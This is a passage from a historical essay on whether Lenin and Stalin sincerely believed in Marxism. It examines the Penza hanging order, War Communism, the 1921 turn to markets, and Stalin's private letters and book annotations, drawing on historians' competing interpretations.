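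The congress met during a revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, where sailors who had supported the Bolsheviks in 1917 were demanding free elections to the soviets. Lenin presented party unity as a matter of survival, but he did not want to end all argument. He opposed an amendment that would have stopped members from electing congress delegates by platform, because he thought a serious disagreement might make such elections necessary again. Still, he could hardly have worked under the ban on factions in 1917. When the Central Committee kept rejecting his calls for an uprising that September, he offered to resign from it so that he could campaign against its policy among ordinary members.

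### The Penza order and other withheld documents

In August 1918 the cities were short of food, and armed detachments were taking grain from the villages under the policy later known as War Communism. Peasants in Penza province, south-east of Moscow, rose against them. On 11 August Lenin (1918), in *Telegram to Comrades Kuraev, Bosh, Minkin, and other Penza communists*, told local officials to hang at least a hundred "kulaks", the party's word for better-off peasants, in public, "so that the people see". The officials were then to publish the names, take all the grain and choose hostages. He wanted people for hundreds of miles around to tremble, and in a postscript he told the officials to find tougher people.

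Soviet troops had already put down the main rising by 8 August. According to the Russian historian Vladlen Loginov, officials did not carry out Lenin's order as written, and arrested thirteen organisers of the revolt instead. This affects how many people died at Penza, but the order still shows what Lenin wanted. He set a minimum number of deaths and chose the victims by their wealth and reputation, regardless of whether they had taken part.

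Soviet editors never completely hid Lenin's severity. In 1931 they published a telegram in which he told officials in Penza to crush the rising with the greatest "speed and ruthlessness", but they withheld the order for hangings that he sent the next day. The Library of Congress (1992) exhibited that order in Washington soon after the archives opened, and Pipes included it in *The Unknown Lenin* (1996), a collection of 113 documents.

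Other documents in the collection are as harsh. A 1997 review in The New York Review of Books quotes an April 1919 order for "merciless arrests" among strikers in Moscow. In a letter of March 1922, when the civil war was over, Lenin demanded the execution of a "very large number" of people who had resisted the seizure of church valuables in the town of Shuia. He told his colleagues not to copy the letter. The Kirkus review of *The Unknown Lenin* quotes an instruction to prepare the terror "secretly--and urgently".

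In late 1919 Lenin drafted a policy for Ukraine that called for treating Jews and townspeople "with an iron rod" and keeping nearly all of them out of government posts. In the margin he wrote that this should be put politely, as "Jewish petty bourgeoisie". He was knowingly using a Marxist class label to disguise the policy. The note is the best single piece of evidence for Pipes's view that the doctrine was a cover, though it shows Lenin disguising only one policy.

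These documents are not a fair sample of what Lenin wrote. The archives had withheld about 3,700 of them because they made him or the Soviet cause look bad, and Pipes then chose about 3 per cent of those. Reichman (1997), in *Richard Pipes. The Unknown Lenin*, complained that only thirty or thirty-five pages of the book had any real substance. The documents therefore cannot show how often Lenin was ruthless, but they do establish that he was, and that he did not leave the cruelty to subordinates.

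Lenin's Penza order suggests that he believed in class war, but it does not show whether he believed in a future classless society. He justified the hangings by the interests of the whole revolution and called the fight with the kulaks the "final decisive battle", echoing the socialist anthem, the *Internationale*. He was writing to officials he wanted to act, and he kept the order from the public, so he had little need of this language if he thought of class war as a slogan for the masses. But a believer in class war could order a hundred hangings without thinking about a classless society, and so could a man who only wanted to stay in power.

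The same collection contains some of the best evidence that Lenin did believe his own theory. In September 1920, after the Red Army had lost its war in Poland, he told a party conference that Britain had reached the stage Russia was at after February 1917. His evidence was the Council of Action, which British trade unionists had formed to stop their government from helping the Poles. He took it for a British soviet. He was badly wrong. The mistake was serious, because he was using it to defend a failed invasion, and it suggests that he saw the world through Marx's theory.

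### "He broke his promises at once, so he never meant them"

The case against Lenin's sincerity about democracy has four premises:

1. He promised democracy before he took power.
2. He broke the promise as soon as keeping it would have cost him power.
3. Nothing had happened in the meantime that forced him to break it.
4. Someone who breaks a promise so soon, without being forced to, never meant to keep it.

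The dates support the second premise as far as the Assembly is concerned. Lenin's defenders attack the others.

The civil war, which many of Lenin's defenders say forced him to act undemocratically, explains a good deal of what he did between 1918 and 1920, but not his closing of the Constituent Assembly. General Kaledin was leading a revolt on the Don by December 1917, and Lenin cited it against the Assembly, but in the same speech he called the revolt hopeless because the working Cossacks opposed it. Large-scale war began only the following summer, and closing the Assembly helped to bring it on, because Socialist-Revolutionary deputies went to the Volga and set up a rival government in the Assembly's name. Lenin's interest in terror also predated the war. In 1908 he had written admiringly of the "nation-wide terror" of the French Revolution. The war only partly explains the ban on factions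 in March 1921, since the White armies had lost by then.

A better defence of Lenin is that he never promised the kind of democracy his critics have in mind. To him democracy meant rule by the working classes through soviets, and a parliament that admitted landowners and factory owners was a lower form of it. He had said so before the election, so he did not invent this view afterwards as an excuse. But if he believed it, he should have accepted defeat when workers voted against him in the soviets, and he did not. The historian Vladimir Brovkin has shown that in the spring of 1918 the Socialist-Revolutionaries and the Mensheviks, a rival Marxist party, won elections in many provincial town soviets, and that the Bolsheviks dissolved a number of these soviets or overrode the results. In June they expelled both parties from the central soviet executive. They also suppressed the strikers of 1919,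 who were workers, and the Kronstadt sailors, who were asking for soviets rather than a parliament.

Lenin could still say that workers who opposed the party had misunderstood their own interests. By that reasoning, "class rule" means whatever the party decides, and no vote could count against it. He had read the 1917 returns accurately, so he was not deceiving himself about how many people supported him then. But he later argued that the state would win the majority over, and he never allowed a free election that could have shown whether it had. That refusal does not show whether he was sincere, because both a cynic and a believer protecting his faith would have avoided such an election.

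The remaining reply is that Lenin expected the dictatorship to be short because a revolution in Germany would rescue it. Russia's workers were a small minority among peasants. A socialist Germany would have had a working-class majority and the industry to supply Russia with machines, so a minority government in Moscow only had to stay in power until the German revolution. The documents from 1920 leave little doubt that Lenin expected revolutions in Europe, and his colleagues shared the hope. In 1923, when he was too ill to govern, the Politburo discussed a German revolution that it expected on 9 November.

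This explains why Lenin could postpone democracy and still believe it was coming, but not why waiting for German workers to revolt required him to silence Russian workers. He also tightened control as hope of a German revolution faded, banning party factions after the defeat in Poland.

The remaining premise, that a man who breaks a promise so quickly never meant it, is false as a general rule, because people make promises sincerely and drop them when they learn what keeping them would require. Lenin promised to respect the Assembly, but he was telling his supporters to keep their rifles ready before he knew the result, so he very probably never intended to obey an Assembly that voted against him. He does seem to have believed in the elected officials and armed citizens of *The State and Revolution* in the summer of 1917, on the assumption that most people would want what his party wanted.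 When they didn't, he kept the party and gave up the elections. His belief in a classless society could survive all of this, because he thought such a society was historically inevitable however the peasants voted.

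## War Communism: a planned leap or a response to emergency

Lenin had only to break a promise to stay in power when he closed the Constituent Assembly. His economic policy is a better test of whether belief guided his actions, because it nearly drove him from power. By the end of War Communism, in early 1921, his government faced strikes, peasant revolts and a naval mutiny. If the leaders adopted the policy because they thought it led to communism, they were acting on belief at great risk to themselves. The policy is poor evidence of belief if they adopted it because the army needed bread.

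Bolsheviks first used the term "War Communism" only at the end of 1920, according to *Utopia i kryzys*, a Polish article on the period. Lenin made it famous the next spring, as he was dropping the policy. The encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online notes that historians still disagree about when the policy began and which measures it included.

### How it worked

The government decided how much grain it needed, and officials divided the total among provinces, villages and households. Armed detachments then collected the grain. The state paid peasants fixed prices in paper money, which inflation soon made almost worthless. Lenin admitted in *The Tax in Kind*, a pamphlet he finished in April 1921, that the state had taken all the peasants' surplus and sometimes part of what they needed themselves, mostly "on loan, for paper money".

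The state took over the banks in December 1917, large factories from June 1918 and most small workshops by the end of 1920. Central boards told factories what to make and where to send it. In the towns, officials handed out rations by social class, with manual workers near the top. Russian Life (2020) reports that "former exploiters" could not get ration coupons and had to take factory work, serve the new authorities or trade their valuables for bread on the black market. Workers depended on the black market too. In 1920 the government added general labour conscription, and Trotsky kept whole army units together to cut timber and mine coal.

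Bolshevik economists meanwhile worked on plans for an economy without money. In his draft of the 1919 party programme, Lenin wrote that nobody could abolish money "at one stroke", but that the party would prepare for its abolition as fast as possible. In the winter of 1920 to 1921 the government stopped charging for many rations and public services, while planners tried to design a unit of labour to replace the rouble.

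The results were terrible. According to the British economic historian Alec Nove, large-scale industry in 1921 produced about a fifth of its 1913 output, and farming produced three fifths. Coal production had fallen from 29 million tonnes to 9 million, and steel from 4.3 million to 0.2 million. By January 1921 retail prices were about 17,000 times as high as in 1913. Between 1922 and 1924 the government replaced the currency three times, and one rouble of the last issue was worth 50 billion original roubles.

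Drought struck the Volga region in 1921, and about five million people died in the famine that followed. The drought was only part of the cause. *War Communism to NEP* (1981) argues that peasants who expected to lose their surplus hid their grain and sowed less. Lih (1990), in *The Bolshevik Sowing Committees of 1920*, thinks this puts too much weight on incentives. For six years the armies had absorbed what the factories made, so peasants had no new tools and increasingly could not grow a surplus even if they wanted to. Either way, villages went into the drought with little grain in reserve.

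### The case for a leap

The American economist Paul Craig Roberts made one of the clearest cases that the Bolsheviks were trying to introduce communism. In *War Communism* (1970), he starts from what Marxists meant by socialism. They thought that producing goods for sale set people against one another, so the purpose of the revolution was to replace the market with planned distribution. Roberts concludes that when the government seized grain and sent it to factories, it was carrying out its original aim in a crude form.

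Roberts then looks at what Lenin wrote at the time. In February 1920, when Lenin thought the war was mostly won, he said that the state had collected its grain by a socialist method, compulsory delivery, and added, "We are certain that it is the correct way". He wanted to use military methods to rebuild the economy in peacetime. Roberts found no statement from these years in which Lenin called the measures temporary.

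Other scholars reach the same conclusion. Richard Pipes thought the Bolsheviks invented the name War Communism to blame the war for a failed experiment. The economist Peter Boettke (1990), in *The Political Economy of Utopia*, treats the policy as an attempt to apply Marx directly, with the war as a secondary influence. Bertrand Patenaude, in *Peasants into Russians*, finds a "utopian essence" in the policy. László Szamuely, a Hungarian economist, argued that Bolshevik theorists regarded state coercion as the main tool for building socialism, though he conceded that he had inferred this from the measures they discussed and that they had perhaps never said it outright.

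Even if Roberts is right about the aim, he doesn't establish that Lenin was sincere. He writes that Lenin either believed the measures would bring socialism or "was forced to pretend" that he did. The Bolsheviks had spent years denouncing the market, and Roberts thinks their slogans would have kept them going even if they had wanted to stop. If so, Lenin was in much the same position as Skinner's Bolingbroke.

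### The case for improvisation

The British economist Maurice Dobb called War Communism "an improvisation in face of economic scarcity and military urgency" and dismissed the grander statements of the time as "flights of leftist fancy". E. H. Carr gave ideas a larger role but thought they mostly came after the policies. He saw the argument for permanent labour conscription as an attempt to justify in theory what the government could not avoid.

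Roberts has a good reply to Dobb, who relied on what Lenin said after War Communism had failed. Dobb also quoted Lenin calling the policy a mistake, and it is hard to see how it could have been a mistake if there was no alternative.

Lih's version is harder to answer because he uses what Bolsheviks wrote in 1920, when their illusions were supposedly at their height. In *Vlast' from the Past*, he disputes the historian Isaac Deutscher's claim that the party mistook desperate expedients for a short cut to communism. Deutscher relied mainly on Trotsky, who defended forced labour that year as a normal right of the workers' state. Lih found that Trotsky also wanted bonuses for good workers. Trotsky would even give an engineer three rations if that raised a factory's output by ten per cent, and he called this an injustice that the country's poverty made necessary. On the third anniversary of the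 revolution, he told his audience that the promised land had once seemed close enough to touch and that the new society still did not exist, which he would hardly have said if he thought communism had nearly arrived.

Lenin's expectations in 1920 are harder to determine. In February he said the Bolsheviks would turn the whole republic into one great cooperative, "perhaps in a few weeks, or in a few months". Six weeks later he wanted anyone who dreamed of a "mythical communism" thrown out of business meetings.

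Separating the policy's direction from its speed resolves much of this disagreement. Roberts has good evidence that the leaders thought state distribution was the right course, and Lih has good evidence that most of them expected it to take a long time. Trotsky later wrote that the government had hoped to pass from War Communism to genuine communism "gradually, but without destroying the system".

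Nove and the Italian economist Silvana Malle take a position between these two views. Nove thought the leaders were reacting to one crisis after another, but that their ideas affected how they reacted. Malle studied the institutions in *The Economic Organization of War Communism* (1985) and found that both doctrine and emergency had shaped them. A government that trusted markets might have responded to the same food shortage by offering peasants higher prices.

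### What the timing suggests

If the war caused these measures, they should have followed the fighting and eased when it stopped.

| Period | State of the war | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 1917 to May 1918 | Scattered fighting; peace with Germany in March | Nationalisation of banks; powers to seize grain |
| June 1918 to December 1919 | Full civil war | Nationalisation of large industry; ban on most private trade; grain quotas |
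| January to April 1920 | Main White armies beaten; war with Poland about to escalate | Labour conscription and labour armies |
| November 1920 to February 1921 | Last White army gone; truce with Poland | Nationalisation of small workshops; free rations; compulsory sowing plans |

The earliest measures count against a purely military explanation. The government gave itself sweeping powers to seize grain in mid-May 1918, about two weeks before a revolt by Czechoslovak troops turned scattered fighting into full civil war. *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, VII*, a web history hostile to Lenin, emphasizes this sequence. Lenin's draft decree on the banks, from December 1917, already included labour conscription and would have required every citizen to join a consumers' society.

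But the cities were hungry before the civil war, and Germany had occupied Ukraine, which grew much of the grain. The tsar's government had tried grain quotas in 1916, and the Provisional Government made grain a state monopoly in 1917, though neither government was Marxist. Lenin's other policies in the spring of 1918 were also cautious. He defended high pay for engineers and wanted to keep some capitalists in business under state control. The British Trotskyist Tony Cliff, in *War Communism (1918–1921)*, thinks Lenin was planning a long period of reform, but the civil war ended those plans. According to an essay in *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, even Nikolai Bukharin, who became War Communism's chief theorist, had not proposed anything like it before the summer of 1918, but most of the party later came to accept it as permanent. Many Bolsheviks therefore seem to have come to believe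 in these methods after they began using them.

Necessity explains the grain quotas at the height of the war well, since the Red Army had millions of men to feed, but it explains the financial measures less well. In May 1919 a congress of finance officials voted to merge local budgets into the state budget, which one historian attributed to the emergency. Roberts points out that the government didn't carry out the merger until the middle of 1920, by which time money had lost most of its importance. A slow wartime bureaucracy might explain the delay, but the officials had also argued for the merger on principle.

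The measures of late 1920 are the best evidence for a planned leap. The last White army left Crimea in mid-November. On 29 November the government nationalised workshops with more than ten workers, or more than five if they used machinery. A few weeks later, a congress of soviets created "sowing committees" to tell peasants how much land to plant.

Lih replies that the fighting had ended but the economic emergency had not. As Lenin put it, there was no bread because there was no coal, and no coal because there was no bread. Until the factories had something to sell, the state could get food only by taking it. Lih also shows that the sowing law was less radical than it seems. Its supporters praised the hard-working peasant on his own farm, and Bolshevik delegates rebelled because they thought parts of it would help the kulaks. Lenin defended the law by saying, "To dream of a transition to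 socialism and collectivization won't do."

This account convincingly explains the sowing committees, but not the seizure of the workshops, which supplied little that the army needed and which the state could not run. Free rations are less certain. They fitted the plan for an economy without money, but by then money was worth so little that the government lost almost nothing by not charging for them.

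### Lenin's admissions

Lenin gave several conflicting explanations of the policy in 1921. In *The Tax in Kind* he wrote that war and ruin had forced it on the party, called it "a makeshift", and claimed credit for it. But on 17 October, in *The New Economic Policy And The Tasks Of The Political Education Departments*, he told party educators that the leaders had made the "mistake of deciding to go over directly to communist production and distribution". The leaders had thought that peasants would hand over enough grain to supply the factories, and that this would amount to communism.

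Those who see War Communism as a planned leap treat this as a confession, but Lih doubts it. In *October 1921* (Lih 2011), he retranslated an article with a similar admission that Lenin published the day after the speech, and he considers the standard English version seriously misleading in places. He notes that Lenin was vague about when the party had miscalculated, and thinks the criticism fits the hopes of 1917 better than the policies of 1920. Lenin had also been disappointed with the progress of socialism since at least 1919, so his disillusionment was not sudden.

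Lenin also had a practical reason to exaggerate the error. On 29 October, at the *Seventh Moscow Gubernia Conference of the Russian Communist Party*, he asked members to accept a further retreat, to ordinary buying and selling for money. He compared the party to a Japanese general who lost thousands of men storming Port Arthur in 1904 before besieging it. Lenin said the assaults had been necessary to test the fortress, but the army had to regard them as a mistake in order to stop repeating them.

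Still, Lih's dating fits the article better than it fits Lenin's speech of 17 October. In that speech, Lenin said that the party's words in early 1918 had been more cautious than its actions over the next two and a half years, and he named grain requisitioning as the direct approach to communism that had failed. He qualified this heavily, saying that the war was partly to blame and that the leaders had never pictured the plan "as definitely and as clearly as that". Twelve days later he said he had reread the party's writings from March and April 1918 and found the same assumption already in them.

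Lenin's public accounts shifted with his audience, so his working notes, which he did not write to persuade a congress, are more useful. In the spring of 1921, in his *Plan Of The Pamphlet The Tax In Kind*, he wrote that in April 1918 and again in April 1920 "we imagined" the change from war to peace as a simple one "on the same lines of policy". The notes suggest that in 1920 the leaders expected to keep wartime methods after the war. That expectation goes beyond improvisation, but it is far from a belief that communism was about to arrive.

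### The switch to markets

In March 1921 the party replaced grain quotas with a tax meant to take less, and let peasants sell what they had left. Private shops and small businesses soon returned, but the state kept the banks, large industry and foreign trade. These changes, known as the New Economic Policy, lasted until Stalin's collectivisation drive at the end of the decade.

Lenin was frank about his reasons. According to *Lenin Explains the Tax in Kind and the New Policy*, he told the party congress that the tax was "primarily and mainly a political question". Workers had struck in Petrograd, the sailors at Kronstadt were in revolt, and peasants were fighting the government in several provinces. He warned that the party could not preserve "the rule of the proletariat" without concessions to the peasants. Roberts concludes that Lenin was willing to sacrifice doctrine to power, which is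 plainly true of the doctrine about markets. But a man who believed that only his party could bring about communism would have made the same choice, so we cannot tell from the retreat alone whether Lenin was a cynic.

The delay before the retreat is evidence against cynicism. Early in 1920 Trotsky proposed replacing the quotas with a tax, but the leadership refused. Another year of requisitioning helped to provoke revolts that could have brought the government down. Someone who cared only about power, and who saw the danger, would have had good reason to accept the proposal. The leaders may have misjudged the risk, and Trotsky's plan was more limited than the later reform, since Lih points out that nobody who favoured a tax in 1920 publicly supported free trade. But the leaders' reluctance to allow trade is what we would expect from people who thought that markets led back to capitalism.

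Lenin's candour supports the same conclusion. In April he more or less said that the war was over and wartime measures were no longer needed. He could have kept to that explanation, but in October he told party members that they had suffered a worse defeat on the economic front than any the White generals had inflicted. He needed some of this bluntness to win them over, but it risked undermining his claim to understand the laws of history. Most likely, he was willing to change his economic methods, but was firmly committed to his goal and even more committed to keeping his party in power.

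Some of Lenin's followers were more attached to the methods of War Communism than he was. At the Moscow conference, a delegate named Semkov objected to talk of state trade by saying, "They didn't teach us to trade in prison." Lenin answered that prison had not taught them to fight or govern either. By then Lenin had endorsed the market, and Semkov had nothing obvious to gain by resisting it, so his complaint is better evidence of conviction than most of the speeches that praised War Communism while it was official policy.

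## What Stalin wrote in private

In public, Stalin rarely said anything as unguarded as Semkov's complaint about trade. But during his long summer holidays in the south, he ran the country largely through letters to the few men he trusted. Historians had argued about his beliefs for some sixty years before they could read those letters.

### Marxism as a cover

People who had worked with Stalin were among the first to say that he cared nothing for ideas. Trotsky thought he was a mediocrity with a narrow, practical mind. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), he argued that Stalin represented a layer of officials who had taken over the revolution and used its language to protect their privileges. A former secretary who defected in the 1920s wrote that Stalin had "only one passion, absolute and devouring: lust for power". The economist Paul Gregory quotes this judgment with approval in *The Four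 Faces of Stalin*.

Some historians judged Stalin less harshly but didn't take his Marxism seriously either. E. H. Carr thought that Russian nationalism moved him more than Marx did. Priestland notes in *Stalin as Bolshevik romantic* that many scholars regarded him as a pragmatic state-builder whose Marxism was "skin-deep".

These writers disagreed about what Stalin really wanted, but if any of them was right, his private papers should differ from his speeches. In private he would write about rivals and appointments if Trotsky was right, or about Russia's strength if Carr was, and keep the talk of classes and the laws of history for his speeches.

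### The letters and the library

Molotov, who headed the Soviet government from 1930, kept more than 85 letters that Stalin sent him between 1925 and 1936. Yale University Press published them in English as *Stalin's letters to Molotov, 1925-1936* (1995). About seventy date from 1930 or earlier. Few survive from later years, and none from 1934, when an assassin killed the Leningrad party leader, Sergei Kirov.

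Molotov may be responsible for the gaps. Khrushchev threw him out of the leadership in 1957, but nobody took his papers, and he gave the letters to the party archive only in 1967. In *Russia's poisonous penpals* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of the book, the historian Harold Shukman points out that Molotov had ten years to sift them. The editors think he held back whatever would incriminate Stalin or himself. He also defended Stalin's record to the end of his life, so he had a motive to remove any letter in which Stalin sneered at the cause.

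Stalin's letters to Kaganovich from 1931 to 1936 fill much of the gap. Kaganovich managed the party's business in Moscow while Stalin was away, and the published correspondence includes his replies and many coded telegrams.

Stalin also wrote in the margins of his books, where he had no correspondent to impress. He owned many thousands of volumes. According to Geoffrey Roberts's *Stalin's Library* (2022), officials planned to turn Stalin's country house into a museum, but dropped the plan after Khrushchev denounced him in 1956. They sent most of the books to other libraries, but archivists saved nearly 400 items that Stalin had marked.

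### What he told Molotov and Kaganovich

Stalin's letters to Molotov suggest that he expected his economic policies to work. In December 1929, as officials were driving peasants into collective farms, he wrote that the movement was growing very fast. He admitted that there were too few tractors, but claimed that peasants who simply pooled their old tools were sowing far more land, in some districts 50 percent more. These figures came from officials who knew what he wanted to hear. He pictured the eyes of the "rightists", Bukharin's supporters, popping out of their heads. Stalin had no need to persuade Molotov, who already agreed with him.

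Stalin was just as keen on the "continuous week", under which factories never closed and workers took their days off in turn. In a letter of 10 August 1929, he told Molotov to push it through over colleagues' objections and predicted it would be among the greatest achievements of Soviet industry (Stalin 1929). Two years later he told factory managers that many of them had rushed into it, that nobody now felt responsible for the machines, and that some plants should go back to a common day of rest. He seems to have believed in the scheme and then changed his mind when it went badly.

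In July 1932, when hungry peasants were taking grain from the collective farms, Stalin used Marxist theory to argue for a law under which thieves would be shot or sent to camps for ten years. Although he could have just given the order, he wrote to Kaganovich and Molotov that capitalism had defeated feudalism by making private property sacred, and that socialism had to make public property sacred to finish off what remained of capitalism. The government issued the law on 7 August.

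Much of the rest is about enemies. In the summer of 1930 silver coins were vanishing from circulation, mainly because the government was printing paper money to pay for new factories and people were hoarding the coins. Stalin blamed "wreckers", the party's word for saboteurs. He told Molotov to purge the finance commissariat and the State Bank and to "definitely shoot two or three dozen wreckers" from their staffs, including ordinary cashiers. Like Lenin at Penza, he chose a number before he knew who the victims would be. He may well have believed there were wreckers in the banks, but he had no evidence against most of the people he proposed to shoot and did not ask for any.

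Stalin explained quarrels within the party in similar terms. In his *Letter to L.M. Kaganovich, August 26, 1931*, he described the infighting among the party leaders of Georgia and Azerbaijan as incredible. He called their conduct anti-party and thought they kept it up because they expected Sergo Ordzhonikidze, a Politburo member and fellow Georgian, to rescue them.

Stalin's letters from the famine year of 1932 reveal the most about what he knew. On 18 June, Stalin (1932) wrote that some fertile districts of Ukraine had fallen into ruin and famine despite a fairly good harvest. He blamed officials for dividing the grain quotas among districts without considering what each could bear. His remedy was to make the party secretaries of sixteen regions and republics personally answerable for farming and that year's grain procurement.

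By August about fifty district committees in Ukraine had called the grain plan unrealistic. On the 11th Stalin wrote to Kaganovich that things there were terrible and that without an effort "we may lose Ukraine". He thought the Ukrainian party was full of rotten elements and agents of Józef Piłsudski, the ruler of Poland. He wanted to replace the republic's party leader and its police chief, and to turn Ukraine into a fortress. In this letter he was worried about disloyalty in the party rather than hunger in the villages.

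Some letters do contain the plain talk about power that Trotsky and Carr would have expected. In September 1930 Stalin wrote to Molotov that the army needed more divisions in case of war with Poland, and proposed to pay for them by selling more vodka. The party had long condemned the tsars for relying on alcohol revenue, but he told Molotov to drop this "false sense of shame" and produce as much as possible. In January 1933 he congratulated Molotov on a speech that had treated the great powers with contempt, adding, "Let them eat it." The nationalist Carr described could have written that, but so could a Marxist who despised capitalist governments.

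### "Two sets of books"

Historians who have studied the private papers mostly reject the older view that Soviet leaders did not believe their own ideology. Davies and Harris quote the historian Ethan Pollock, who found that the Soviet Union "did not keep two sets of books, at least on ideological questions". Stephen Kotkin, who has written two volumes of a planned three-volume biography of Stalin, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that declassified papers showed Stalin and other communists speaking behind closed doors just as they did in public.

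Pollock's qualification matters because the leaders did say different things in public and in private about matters of fact. The Soviet press denied that there was a famine, while Stalin used the word "famine" in a private letter. His papers are therefore evidence that he believed the doctrine, but they also show that he lied about the results of applying it.

In 2002 the Dutch historian Erik van Ree published the first systematic study of Stalin's political thought, for which he went through Stalin's library. Davies and Harris report that he found the non-fiction overwhelmingly Marxist. Van Ree concluded that Stalin was a committed Marxist in a broad sense. He traced policies that look like Stalin's inventions, such as revolution from above and socialism in one country, to Marx's followers or to older revolutionaries such as the French Jacobins. Only the extreme chauvinism of Stalin's last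 years was hard to fit into this account.

This makes Stalin look more sincere, but it also makes his sincerity less informative. If Marxism was loose enough to include both parliamentary socialists and Stalin, he could believe in it and still choose the parts that suited a dictator, as van Ree thinks he did.

David Priestland distinguishes a scientific strain of Marxism, which expects economic forces and technology to bring about socialism, from a romantic strain, which relies on will, heroism and political consciousness. He argues that Stalin, like other Bolsheviks, moved between the two but leaned towards the romantic one. He quotes Stalin telling the 1939 party congress that officials with little grasp of Marxism-Leninism were likely to fail at their work and to degenerate. A leader who thinks like this will blame a bad harvest on somebody's attitude, as Stalin did in his letters about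 grain.

Geoffrey Roberts reports finding "not a single hint" of reservations about communism in thousands of pages of Stalin's annotations. In the 1940s, Stalin wrote in the margin of an obscure military journal that the most important thing was knowledge of Marxism.

Stalin was candid in his marginal notes, so the lack of doubts in them is some evidence that he believed in Marxism. When the biologist Trofim Lysenko, whom he supported, claimed that every science had a class character, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" on the text and asked whether this applied to mathematics. He was willing to mock a Marxist argument that he thought silly. If he had thought the whole doctrine silly, some notes mocking it would probably have survived.

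Stalin was much less sincere about his own cult. Davies and Harris describe David Brandenberger's finding that Stalin knew the worship of a leader was hard to reconcile with Marxism. He cut passages about himself from the party's official history, which educated readers would study, but allowed a separate heroic biography for "simple people", who he thought could not start with Lenin. He was manipulating his readers to lead them to a doctrine that he seems to have believed himself.

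### Performance and habit

Even in his private letters, Stalin was writing for an audience. Molotov and Kaganovich were his accomplices, and they had to carry out what he wrote and justify it to others. Other people sometimes read the letters too. At the end of his August 1929 instructions on grain, Stalin asked Molotov to show them to Anastas Mikoyan, the trade commissar, and said he hoped there would be no disagreement. The argument about sacred property may have been a draft of what Kaganovich and Molotov were to tell the rest of the Politburo.

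Gregory gives an example of how insincere Stalin could be, even in a message as private as his letters to Molotov. On 25 September 1936, Stalin told the Politburo that Genrikh Yagoda, the head of the secret police, was not up to his job. The next day he sent Yagoda a warm message asking him to take over the ministry of communications, saying that without a good minister there, the leadership felt it was "missing our hands". Yagoda was arrested six months later and shot in 1938.

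Gregory thinks that everything in Stalin's manner served his pursuit of power, and that Stalin had the cashiers shot to shift the blame for shortages. If Gregory is right about the cashiers, Stalin kept up the pretence about "wreckers" even in a secret letter to his closest ally, and historians could not treat the Marxist phrases in his other letters as frank either. But Gregory also writes that Stalin "truly hated enemies of socialism", whom he defined as anyone opposed to him. Stalin could therefore have pursued power single-mindedly while believing that he was defending the revolution.

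Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian of Soviet society, has doubts about Stalin's whole personal archive. *Just like that* (Fitzpatrick 2018), her review of Kotkin's second volume, calls it "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art" and concludes that the inner man remains hidden. Even Geoffrey Roberts compares Stalin to a method actor whose lifelong roles became part of him. That would make him sincere by the end, but his private papers would then record only the role, with no separate private view to compare it with.

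Habit could also explain some of the language, since words such as "kulak" and "anti-party" were the ordinary vocabulary of Stalin's work. But it is a poor explanation for the July 1932 letter, where Stalin built an argument instead of repeating a phrase. It also doesn't explain why he kept marking up works of Marxist philosophy and economics when he was old and ill and no one could remove him from power. After the war he spent hours with economists who were writing a textbook, though a cynic could have settled for a dull one. Pollock found that he was trying to get new ideas from the economists, but they were too frightened to offer any and waited for him to tell them the answer.

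### Belief and manipulation together

Lars Lih, who co-edited the letters to Molotov, found in them a "unique blend of cynicism and belief, manipulation and sincerity". In his introduction, he describes a story Stalin told again and again, in which the party has the right policy but hostile or lazy officials spoil it, so the leaders must check up on them, expose them and throw them out. The story was useful to Stalin because it meant he was never at fault, but Lih thinks he also believed it.

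The combination is clearest in a letter Stalin sent in October 1930 to Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, head of the secret police. Menzhinsky's men had arrested an engineer, Leonid Ramzin, who confessed to plotting a foreign invasion. Stalin told Menzhinsky what Ramzin and other prisoners should be made to talk about next, above all the date of the invasion and the reasons for its delay. Yet he discussed their answers as if they were intelligence about Poland and France, and he hoped that publishing them would put off an attack for a year or two. He was treating evidence he had helped to write as a source of information, rather like the official in the philosophers' example who plants false records and later believes them.

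Other readers of the same letters give more weight to Stalin's pursuit of power. Alan Bullock, who wrote a joint biography of Hitler and Stalin, was struck by Stalin's "unrelenting concentration on power" in the letters from the 1920s. The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who helped edit both collections, uses them mainly to trace how Stalin built a personal dictatorship. Historians still dispute how far Stalin controlled decisions. Khlevniuk calls Stalin's habit of retreating when a policy ended in disaster "crisis pragmatism". Davies and Harris note that the tone of Stalin's colleagues changed from friendly informality in the early 1930s to flattery ten years later.

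Khlevniuk's evidence is compatible with Lih's, since a believer may also retreat to keep power, as Lenin did in 1921. But it limits what the letters can prove, because Stalin did not have to choose between the doctrine and his own position in any of those quoted here.

Kotkin has become more insistent about belief over time, but he does not think it excludes cynicism. In July 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, that the main lesson of the secret archives was that "the communists were communists". He pointed out that the young Stalin, an excellent pupil, gave up the career ahead of him for some twenty years of poverty, prison and exile. He also said that belief, suspended disbelief and cynicism coexist in almost everybody. He was talking about party members who confessed to crimes they had not committed,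 but the description also fits Stalin in his letter to Menzhinsky.

Kotkin's two published volumes end with the German invasion of June 1941. The third, *Totalitarian Superpower*, will cover the war and Stalin's last years. Kotkin told Cowen in 2024 that it was still several years away (*Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography*). It was still unpublished at the end of 2025, when the economist Brad DeLong mentioned a publication date of July 2026 but doubted it (*Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology*).

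### Marxism without equality

Even if Stalin believed all the Marxism in his letters, that would not prove he believed in equality. His public statements about equality are more useful than his private ones because they were unwelcome to many of his own supporters.

On 23 June 1931 Stalin told a conference of industrial managers that workers were changing factories so often that some plants lost a third of them within six months. He blamed "levelling", the practice of paying skilled and unskilled workers nearly the same. He said it was intolerable for a steel roller to earn no more than a sweeper, or an engine driver no more than a copying clerk. Trade unionists had defended narrow pay differences as a gain of the revolution. Stalin replied that the levellers were contradicting Marx and Lenin, who had expected pay to depend on work until the higher phase of communism.

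The writings of Marx and Lenin partly supported the speech, which Stalin's critics regard as a betrayal of socialism. Both men had accepted unequal pay as a temporary defect, but Stalin wanted to widen the differences. In 1934 he told a party congress that equality in people's needs and personal lives was a petty-bourgeois absurdity, fit for a sect of ascetics.

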